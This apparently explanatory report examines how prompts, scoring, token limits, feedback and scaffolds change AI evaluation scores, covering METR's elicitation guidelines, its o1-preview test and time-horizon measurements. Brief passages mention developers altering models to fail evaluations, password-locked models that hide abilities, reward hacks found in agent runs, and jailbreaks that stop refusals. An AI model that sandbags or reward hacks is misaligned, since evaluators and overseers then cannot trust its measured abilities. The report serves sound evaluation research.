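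Luck does not plausibly explain the largest model's result. The test questions were separate from those used to select the prompts, so selection did not inflate the scores, and a gap of 9 points on about 1,300 mathematics problems is roughly seven standard errors. The prompts affected the scores, but it is less clear that their irrelevance was the cause.

### Instructions in disguise

The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on graduate-level science questions describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot. This resembles a multiple-choice question. The winning prompt for the murder mysteries tells the model to identify the "correct" vector on a star chart.

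Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make models choose option A whatever the question. One such prompt describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. Prompts of this type made Qwen3.5-27B pick A on 99.7 percent of the science questions, compared with 92.2 percent for a direct order to always pick the first answer. Replacing the imagery with strings of nonsense lowered the figure to 57 percent, so the imagery evidently conveyed the instruction to pick A.

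The researchers checked whether their prompts were unrelated to the tasks by comparing numerical summaries of the meaning of the prompts and task descriptions. The prompts were about as similar to the tasks as random text was. This is good evidence that the subject matter differs, but a prompt about an unrelated subject, such as tiles, can still convey an instruction that applies to the task, such as "choose one and say nothing else".

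The researchers also looked for a single prompt per model that would work on all seven benchmarks. The best one for Qwen3.5-27B tells the model to remove conversation, context and justification and to output only the result. It doesn't mention archivists or tiles, and it averaged 73.3 percent, as good as the prompts found separately for each benchmark. On the science questions, nonsense prompts did about as well as readable ones (55.2 percent against 54.4), but the example Batorski and colleagues print contains the plain English phrases "No extra text", "Stop now" and "Do not write more".

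### The 256-token limit

Models tend to do better when they write out their working, so asking for only the answer would normally be a poor way to raise a model's score. But Batorski and colleagues cut off every response at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. A model that reasons step by step about a hard question can easily reach that limit before stating its answer, and software that looks for a final answer will then mark the response wrong.

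The low baselines suggest that this happened often. Qwen, the model's developer, reports that Qwen3.5-27B scores 86.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, and 85.5 percent on GPQA Diamond. In the experiment, the model scored 41.9 percent on MMLU-Pro with step-by-step prompting and 33.3 percent on questions from GPQA, where random guessing would score 25 percent. With the irrelevant prompts it reached 67.1 and 54.4 percent, still far below Qwen's figures. Qwen3.5-27B reasons at length by default, and Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for most queries, 128 times the limit in the experiment.

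The gains over step-by-step prompting also follow the pattern that truncation would produce. They were largest on MMLU-Pro (25 points) and GPQA (21), where many questions need long working. There was no gain on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but the model already scored about 96 percent there and had little room to improve. A very small model may not benefit because skipping its working could lose it as many correct answers as it gains by finishing in time.

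Batorski and colleagues tried to rule out parsing problems by adding the same request for a "Final answer" line to their hand-written prompts. That doesn't help if the model's output stops before that line.

Truncation may not explain everything. The prompt selected for Qwen3.5-27B on competition mathematics casts it as a scribe and asks it to describe the quill and the smell of the ink, but doesn't ask for a short answer. The selected prompts still averaged 46 percent there, against 33 percent for step-by-step prompting. However, that test had only 100 questions, so the gap is a little under two standard errors. Running both prompts again with a limit of 32,768 tokens would test the truncation explanation directly. If the gap closed, it would show that the archivist prompt had worked by making answers shorter.

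### The same words on another model

Prompts found for one model mostly did badly on others. With the best prompt found for it on school mathematics, OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7 percent. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8 percent with the same prompt, compared with 53.2 percent with prompts found for Qwen. Prompts often transferred poorly between benchmarks too. OLMo still scored 84.8 percent on school mathematics with its prompt for competition mathematics, but only 14.2 percent with its prompt for medical questions.

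Batorski and colleagues conclude that the effects are generally specific to a model and a benchmark. The evidence is fairly good for models but weaker for benchmarks, where some of the failures probably come from the answer format. The multiple-choice prompts they print ask for an option letter, which is never the right answer to a word problem. If the medical prompt also asked for a letter, its low score is little evidence about the effect of the imagery. A single prompt also succeeded on all seven benchmarks, which suggests that part of the effect is general.

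Earlier research had found that even punctuation can affect scores. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the capitalization, spacing and separators in prompts for 53 tasks without changing the words. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by as much as 76 points between formats. Across models and tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, though chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 5 points if the ten formats were equally good and tested on 1,000 examples. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another.

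In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested 24 prompt variations on 11,000 questions from 11 tasks. Adding a space to the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers, but its accuracy fell only from 78.6 percent to 78.5 or 78.4 because the changes for better and worse almost cancelled out.

They also tested the promise of a tip. Offering $10 raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2 model from 41.8 to 52.6 percent, while offering $1,000 lowered the accuracy of the largest from 65.0 to 56.9 percent. With 11,000 questions, both Llama 2 differences are well beyond chance. The viral advice to offer tips had become popular through ChatGPT, but no offer changed ChatGPT's accuracy by more than 0.6 points.

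The most useful of their results for dangerous capability evaluations may be the one on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to stop a model from refusing. An evaluator might well add one before asking about a dangerous subject, to prevent under-elicitation, but it can cause under-elicitation instead. On these ordinary tasks, a jailbreak that forbids the phrases models use to refuse lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 78.6 to 67.1 percent. Another, which asks the model to play an immoral character, lowered it to 6.3 percent, mainly because ChatGPT refused to answer.

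Rewording may also affect tests of how a model tends to behave, though the evidence is weak. In a five-day project in 2026, a small team reworded seven questions in 26 ways to see whether 14 models became more dishonest, persuasive or sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Most effects varied from one model or test to another. Framing a question as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, mostly in weaker models. But with so many comparisons and only four runs of each reworded question, that pattern could be due to chance.

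### Effects that come from the scoring

Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. They first scored the multiple-choice questions with a common method that selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using a written answer. If a template encourages the model to start its reply in an unexpected way, this method can select the wrong option even when the model would have written the right answer.

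On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under this method ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. On competition mathematics, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable scores without a language model as judge.

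Sclar and colleagues also based their main results on probabilities, so their largest gaps probably overstate how much formatting changes what a model can do. They found even larger gaps when they checked the written output, but they checked only whether it began with the expected answer, which is rigid in another way.

Hua and colleagues go too far when they suggest that prompts have little effect on whether answers are correct. They also had people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions in all 12 templates. On 48 percent of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Meincke and colleagues found similar changes on individual questions when they used "please" and "I order you" in prompts.

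Scoring can also exaggerate how much training improved a model. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Before this training, one model answered a science question by writing that the correct answer was B. Afterwards it wrote B inside a box, a mathematical notation that much scoring software looks for. Software that read only the box counted the second answer but not the first.

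Lyu scored the same stored answers twice, once with software copied from public projects and once with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer in either format. Across four pairs of models, the average gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics was 22.5 points with the first method and 4.0 with the second, so 82 percent of the reported gain came from a change in answer format. When language models graded the answers instead, the figure was 77 percent. A larger pair of models trained by a different method showed almost no such effect.

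Evaluators can use the same method to check a prompt. If a new line raises the score, they can rescore the stored answers from both versions with a more tolerant scoring program, which takes almost no compute. If the gain disappears, the line changed where the model put its answer. This problem is more likely to affect multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge than hacking tests that the agent passes by retrieving a secret string. No scoring program can recover an answer that a token limit cut off, so evaluators also need to count the answers that reached the limit.

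### What automated search keeps

A program that tries hundreds of prompts can produce superstitions much faster than a person. Suppose 96 candidate prompts, none of which has any effect, are each compared with the plain prompt on five fresh sets of questions. Ignoring ties, each candidate has an even chance of winning on each set. About 48 will win on the first set, 12 on all of the first three, and 3 on all five. Anyone who saw only the results for those 3 would find them persuasive.

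In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had Llama 2 70B optimise its own instructions for school mathematics. A search using 50 questions produced a *Star Trek*-style prompt that told the model to plot a course through turbulence. With this prompt, the model scored 66 percent on those questions but 52 percent on 50 others, where it scored 60 percent with no system message (the general instructions that come before the question). The difference of four questions between the prompt and no system message is well within chance, so the separate questions give no reason to think that the prompt helped or hurt. A search using 100 questions produced a prompt with which the model scored 61 percent on them and 60 percent on a separate 100, where it scored 63 percent without a system message.

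Battle and Gollapudi nevertheless recommend optimising prompts automatically, partly because they ranked prompts by the average of the two scores, one of which the search had tried to maximise. A fair test would use only the separate questions and compare the score with the chosen prompt to the score with no system message.

A search run that way can eliminate superstitions, because it can include a version of the prompt without a habitual line and drop the line if it doesn't help. But if a team looks at the test score, adjusts the search and runs it again, the test questions gradually become part of the development set.

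Testing a prompt on new questions can show whether it scored well by luck, but not whether it benefited from a flaw shared by the search and the test. Batorski and colleagues kept their test questions separate but applied the same 256-token limit throughout, so a prompt that scored well by keeping answers short would also score well on the test. To detect this, evaluators need to change the conditions as well as the questions, by raising the token limit or using a second scoring program.

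A team that finds the archivist prompt should also compare it, on new questions, with a plain request to give only the final answer. If the plain request does as well, the team has learned that the archivist prompt helped by shortening answers, and can decide whether it wants short answers from this model. If the archivist prompt still scores higher with generous token limits and careful scoring, the team should use it, even if it looks silly, and test it again on the next model. Someone trying to misuse the model could run the same search and would have no reason to reject a prompt for being strange.

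## METR's elicitation guidelines and its test of o1-preview

Evaluators can raise a model's score by searching for better prompts, or by reading its failed runs, working out what went wrong and fixing whatever is easy to fix. METR based its 2024 elicitation guidelines, a companion to its example protocol, on the second approach. The goal is a score that reflects what someone could get from the model with moderate further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work in advance.

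METR had several reasons for not simply testing a model as it comes. Someone who stole the model could fine-tune it, and users of a popular product will try many prompts. A developer might also have altered the model so that it fails the evaluation tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

### From basic elicitation to a signed report

Evaluators start by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They give it a scaffold that lets it at least reason in writing, run commands and manage tasks too long to fit in its context (the text it can take in at once). The model should not be noticeably worse at these basics than the previous generation. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators use the one that performs best.

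They then run the model on the development set and sort the causes of failure into three kinds:

| Kind | Is there a fix? | Example | What evaluators do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy one that would work on almost any task | The agent software accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix the problem and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
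| Real | No obvious one | The model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | An easy one for this task, which may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Leave it if they made a reasonable attempt on the development set, or treat it as spurious |

METR counts refusals on ethical grounds as spurious failures, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. It counts other bad habits as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and if the mistake recurs, mostly in the same direction. Under this test, always assuming that tasks are easier than they are is a spurious failure, while sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens an approach will use is a real one.

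The evaluators fix the most important causes of failure, run the development tasks again and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can also stop after fixing the five biggest causes. They run the test set only after they have stopped making fixes.

The evaluators next check for red flags, such as wildly different scores on the same task or failures on easy tasks. They also try the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether it scores about as expected. In their report, they explain every test run that fell short of the best possible score. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score.

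METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation under the guidelines or confirmed that the kinds of failure behave as described. METR also warned, in its overview of its evaluation resources, that the result could be too low if evaluators overlook fixable failures and too high if they wrongly treat failures as spurious.

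### Forgiving failures but protecting successes

The guidelines deliberately lean towards a higher score. Evaluators may exclude or redo runs that failed for spurious reasons, but they may not use this discretion to lower the score. If the score drops significantly after they exclude or redo runs, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. The rule makes sense when a developer tests its own model, because the developer could otherwise find a reason to throw out inconvenient successes.

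METR also makes it hard to dismiss a surprisingly good result. To conclude that the model memorised an answer, evaluators need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, and not just an unusually high score on one task. They should alter and rerun a task that seems too easy only if they find a clear bug or new human attempts show that it has become significantly easier.

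Suppose a model solves 16 of 40 tasks, and six of the 24 failures happened because the computers running the test crashed. The model solved 16 of the other 34 tasks, or 47 percent. If the six tasks are about as hard as the rest, rerunning them would add about three successes and bring the total to 47 percent as well. The evaluators' choice determines the result:

- If they leave the crashes as failures, the score is 40 percent.
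- If they fix the computers and rerun the six tasks, the expected score is 47 percent.
- If they count all six as successes, the score is 55 percent.

Counting the crashes as failures would be under-elicitation. Counting all six as successes would be over-elicitation, and would put the model on the wrong side of a 50 percent threshold of concern. It is reasonable to count a failed run as a success when the outcome is clear, for example when the agent found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format. A crash in the first minute doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded.

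Rerunning can also inflate a score if the evaluators mistake ordinary bad luck for a spurious failure. If the model solves each task with probability p, and they rerun a fraction f of its failures without having fixed anything that matters, then

expected score = p + f × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.4, rerunning a quarter of the failures raises the expected score to 46 percent, and rerunning all of them raises it to 64 percent. The gain is smaller if tasks vary in difficulty, because the failures are mostly on hard tasks. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, rerunning all the failures would raise the expected score to 55 percent. The score rises in each case because evaluators rerun the failures but keep the lucky successes. When a fix could affect every run, evaluators can avoid this bias by rerunning the successes as well.

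The instruction to use the best-performing version invites the winner's curse, so evaluators need to choose the version on the development set.

### Which rules would catch a superstition

A superstitious practice could easily arise in the development loop. Suppose a model has a 15 percent chance of giving up early on any task, and it gives up on three of 20 development tasks. The evaluators add a sentence telling it to persevere, which has no effect. The model still has an 18 percent chance of giving up at most once on the next run, which would make the sentence seem to have worked. Regression to the mean makes such false successes more likely, because the evaluators chose this failure for being common in the first run. The guidelines do not require an ablation of the new sentence. An outside reviewer can check that the evaluators tried to fix a failure, but not whether the fix worked.

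One of METR's red flags is a development score significantly higher than the test score, which suggests that the evaluators have tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. This check can easily miss the problem. In the earlier example with ten equally good prompts, the winning prompt's expected score falls from 52 percent on the development tasks to 40 percent on new tasks. If the development and test sets are the same size, a standard significance test would detect that gap only about one time in seven. Larger sets would not help, because the part of the winning score due to luck shrinks at the same rate as the error in the comparison.

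Even when the check fails, the test score would still be unbiased, which is the main purpose of a separate test set, but the useless prompt would stay. When evaluators suspect overfitting, METR suggests that they also run a less closely tuned agent on the test tasks. This is the closest the guidelines come to an ablation. It removes much of the tuning at once, so it could show that the tuning as a whole did harm, but not which step was responsible. It would be more useful as a routine check, because a harmful step that lowers both scores equally creates no gap between them that would make evaluators suspicious.

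Large differences between runs of the same task are another red flag. METR's example is an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Such scores give evaluators good reason to doubt any improvement measured over a few runs of that task. Consistent scores are less informative, since a prompt can do equally well on every rerun and still do badly on new tasks, as very rude prompts did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

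A second team is the best safeguard against an elicitation habit that hides a capability. If it works from its own scaffold and prompts, it won't repeat the first team's mistake and may get a higher score. A second team would probably not expose a useless prompt line, because both teams could reach the same score with or without it. It would also miss a harmful line that both teams had copied from the same template. METR doesn't expect evaluators to rule out every improvement, since one of 100 untried strategies might work. They only have to declare that they know of none that would predictably work.

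Testing the procedure on GPT-4 could make outdated instructions look sound, because an instruction that helped GPT-4 will pass this check but may hurt a newer model's performance. METR also mentions a stricter, optional test on a model trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password.

### The test of o1-preview

In September 2024, METR had a few days to elicit OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, when such models were still unfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version on August 26 and o1-preview itself on September 3, and finished testing on September 9.

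With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than the public models of the time on METR's set of agent tasks. It seemed to have trouble using tools and responding to the results. But it seemed better than those models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. METR therefore adapted the scaffold to these strengths. In the new agent, o1-preview gave advice to other models, and the agent chose among several options at each step. This agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model, did with METR's standard scaffold.

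If METR had reported only the first result, it would have understated o1-preview's capabilities. It didn't treat the second result as the model's limit either, because a little work on the scaffold had produced a large gain and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. METR concluded that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not exceed the best public model, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". That was the right conclusion under its own guidelines, since METR expected more computation or a little fine-tuning to raise the score and so couldn't declare that it knew of no easy way to improve it.

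OpenAI's summary compares the simple scaffold with the adapted one as a whole, so it is harder to tell which changes mattered. METR also tried the adaptations on other models, where the effects were smaller and mixed. This is a useful control, because choosing among several options takes extra computation that might have helped any model. It suggests that the changes suited o1-preview in particular. But if METR developed the changes on the same tasks it reported, some of o1-preview's advantage could be luck, since METR didn't tune them for the other models.

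The control also can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the choice among options. That would take four agents: one with neither change, one with only the advice, one with only the choice among options, and one with both. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 agents, although removing one change at a time from the full version would take only six. The adapted agent also included other models, so to see how much o1-preview contributed, METR would need another version in which one of those models gave the advice. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 10-point effect takes around 385 attempts per agent, which is a lot to fit into six days.

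Evaluators may not get a clear answer even with more time. In March 2024, METR published an experiment with 195 tasks it had not used to develop its agents. GPT-4 solved 30 percent of them with a basic scaffold and 38 percent with better tools, revised prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions. The difference was not statistically significant, so METR could not be sure that the changes had helped together, let alone individually.

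### Tuning in the time-horizon measurements

METR's best-known measurements since then are time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR fits a curve to the model's results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

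Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half gives

time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Because the horizon is an exponential, a modest gain from elicitation can change it a lot. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time was roughly a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. If a new prompt or chance raises success from 50 to 60 percent on tasks at the horizon, and α changes by the same amount for all tasks, the horizon becomes about 1.6 times as long.

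METR keeps its tuning separate from its measurements. For the shortest tasks in the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote every task before seeing any model attempt it and developed the prompt on other tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in 2026 staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Software and human reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which the agent gets a good score without properly doing the task, and correct the scores where necessary. This routine check of suspicious successes makes up for one of the main weaknesses of the 2024 guidelines.

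The amount of tuning still varies between models. In the March 2024 experiment, METR developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5, which might have done better with as much tuning. One of METR's two main scaffolds, Triframe, began as a scaffold for o1-preview, and METR was still using it with GPT-5. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the simpler ReAct, which takes one action after another. In February 2026, METR compared its scaffolds with the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic had built for their own models and found no significant difference.

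Uneven tuning matters more when comparing two models than when estimating the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, or roughly ten times. If better tuning had doubled the horizons of the newest models relative to the oldest, the corrected doubling time would be just under eight months. But the same factor of two could easily reverse the ranking of two models released within a few months of each other. METR cautioned in January 2026 that its error bars had typically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models.

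Later that month, METR published new estimates for 14 models. It had expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the AI Security Institute developed. The table shows the earlier and new estimates, in minutes, for the seven models for which METR listed both.

| Model | Old estimate | Old 95 percent interval | New estimate |
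|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 2.5 to 10.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 4.0 to 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 28 to 94 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44 to 144 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 320 |

Six of the seven new estimates fall within the old intervals, and the other is just below. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one, some with changes.

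METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and this more sensitive comparison found a difference. All five Inspect estimates were within the Vivaria intervals, but when METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. If the software made no difference, two or more significant results out of five would occur only about 2 percent of the time. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect.

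METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or the prompts, and that Vivaria's had "for some reason" produced slightly better performance. On the new set of tasks the difference almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The old setup may have contained something useful that nobody had identified, but the benefit did not show up consistently across both sets.

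The change in GPT-4o's horizon may also look more important than it is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models as the time humans take to complete them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so within that range a small change in a model's success rate can correspond to a large change in its horizon.

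For the strongest models, the choice of which failures to forgive can affect the result more than any prompt. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model fails very few tasks, bugs and broken tasks are likely to make up a larger share of its failures. If it fails 20 of the 228 tasks, forgiving ten of those failures halves its failure rate.

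## What scaffolds and token budgets do to a score

Some of the failures that METR's evaluators sort by hand happen because an agent ran out of tokens. The simplest fix is a larger budget, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps. Researchers at the AI Security Institute ran six models on five benchmarks and added the institute's existing results on two hacking tests. In total, the study covered 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from April 2025 to April 2026.

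In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part and the summary replaced it. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if the model kept submitting the same answer. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions.

The table shows how much the average score rose from the budget evaluators usually allow to the largest budget in the experiment. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

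| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
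| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical advice | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets as ten to a thousand times the usual ones. For the two software benchmarks, this is true only compared with the smallest budgets in use. Their budgets were less than twice the largest already in use, so the gains there were small partly because evaluators already allowed many tokens. On HealthBench, even 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because a gain of 11.7 points on 12 problems is fewer than two problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

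One hacking test had 71 tasks in which the agent must find a secret string, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network and allowed up to 100 million. All ten models that took the first test were still improving when they reached the limit, as were three of the five that took the second. To decide this, the researchers calculated

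growth at the limit = [score(B) − score(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where B is the largest budget, and counted a model as still improving if the result was at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low bar. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a rise of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough, and with 355 attempts per model, two late successes would clear it. So the hacking scores had not levelled off, but a larger budget might have added only a little.

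### Why small budgets can hide progress

Suppose every tenfold increase in tokens adds 5 points to an older model's score and 15 points to a newer one's. A budget ten times too small then understates the older model's ability by 5 points and the newer one's by 15, so it understates the progress between them by 10 points.

McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern most clearly on the 71 hacking tasks. Newer models' scores rose faster with additional tokens once the models had begun to solve some of the tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across ten models. The correlation was 0.6 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but with only six models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in seven. On the other three benchmarks it was close to zero. The claim that fixed budgets increasingly understate what new models can do therefore has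 good support for hacking but little elsewhere.

Even a tight token limit still captures part of newer models' progress, because they tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets on every benchmark in this analysis. Most of the improvement between generations came from solving tasks that earlier models could not and from solving tasks more reliably. Newer models also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks.

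### When a customary budget becomes a superstition

An unchanged token limit that gave earlier models plenty of room can handicap later ones, just as a prompt that helped an earlier model can stop being useful. The research group Epoch AI allowed 100,000 tokens for FrontierMath problems in early 2025 and raised the limit to a million later that year. McFadyen and colleagues then found that another tenfold increase still helped some models.

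Evaluators have good reasons to limit tokens, including cost and the need to compare models on equal terms. They may also want to match what an attacker could afford, but this justifies a low limit less often than it seems to. For example, attempts on The Last Ones used up to 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for it, which many amateurs could pay.

A customary budget is superstitious only if evaluators keep it without checking whether scores are still rising when the tokens run out. Checking this is much easier than checking whether a line in a prompt helps, because one long run also gives the result for every smaller budget. The log records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, so evaluators can work out the score at any smaller limit, provided the model doesn't pace itself according to its budget. If the last doubling of the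 budget added nothing, the limit didn't lower the score on those tasks.

Counting the attempts that ran out of tokens takes even less work. When models received feedback on whether their answers were correct, 13 percent of TerminalBench attempts used up their 10 million tokens without a correct answer, compared with 0.3 percent of SWE-Bench Pro attempts at 30 million. Evaluators with money for more tokens should spend it on tests like TerminalBench, where more attempts run out.

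### Telling the model whether it is right

In the condition without feedback, a model received the same message after every answer, "Your answer has been saved", and an invitation to refine the answer or try something different. In the condition with feedback, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended after the first correct one. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the feedback was the number of points earned.

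Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks. The gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where later answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, later answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

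Whether the higher score is right depends on what feedback an attacker would get. Someone trying to break into a computer usually learns at once whether an exploit worked, so an evaluator who withheld that information would under-elicit the model. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. A person who asks a model why a laboratory procedure failed has no such check. Testing each suggestion could take weeks and use up scarce materials, so an evaluator who gave the model instant feedback would over-elicit it relative to what that person could achieve.

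Even a hacking benchmark can be too lenient, because it lets an agent fail hundreds of times without consequence, while a real network may lock the attacker out or alert its owners after a few failures. The evaluator should give the agent whatever feedback the target system would reveal, and count failed attempts if a real defender would notice them.

Feedback can also let a model succeed by elimination. On a question with four options, a model that hears "wrong" needs at most three more guesses. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but questions with short exact answers can have a milder form of the same problem. If each new guess has an independent 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 12 guesses is right is

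1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent

Someone who can check every guess will find the answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for someone who has to pick one blindly.

The condition without feedback doesn't fully remove this advantage, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, without requiring the model to identify which one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Crediting the best answer also means that extra tokens can never lower a score, even if they make the final answer worse.

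Splitting a budget among several attempts raises the same issue. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the tokens for one long attempt among ten short ones, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 percent. They counted a question as solved if any of the ten attempts solved it. On SWE-Bench Pro the gain was only 3 points, and splitting didn't help when the total budget was below 23 million tokens, because the short attempts ended before the work was done.

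### How much a scaffold can add

McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold in their main experiment, but a better scaffold can also raise scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared results from their own simple scaffold with the best public results on SWE-Bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent with the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one. The simple scaffold provided a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages. The best scaffolds typically use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, for instance with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again.

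Chance can explain only a few of those 29 points, since the benchmark has 500 tasks. But the two scaffolds differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which differences helped, and prompts written for one benchmark may help less with other work.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026. They expected 54 percent with ordinary elicitation and 87 percent with strong elicitation on SWE-Bench Verified, but 55 and 66 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because far less effort had gone into elicitation there. A small gap can therefore mean that few people have looked for better elicitation methods, so it is weak evidence that a low hacking score is accurate.

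### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require them to search the web, read files and reason through several steps. Five models attempted each of 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to single out a comparison because it looks impressive.

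The first scaffold, ReAct, has a single agent alternate between reasoning and acting. In the second, a planner proposes steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater checks the answer and can send it back. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, leaving out attempts that ended in a technical error.

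| Model | ReAct (different tools) | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 53 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 75 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 85 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

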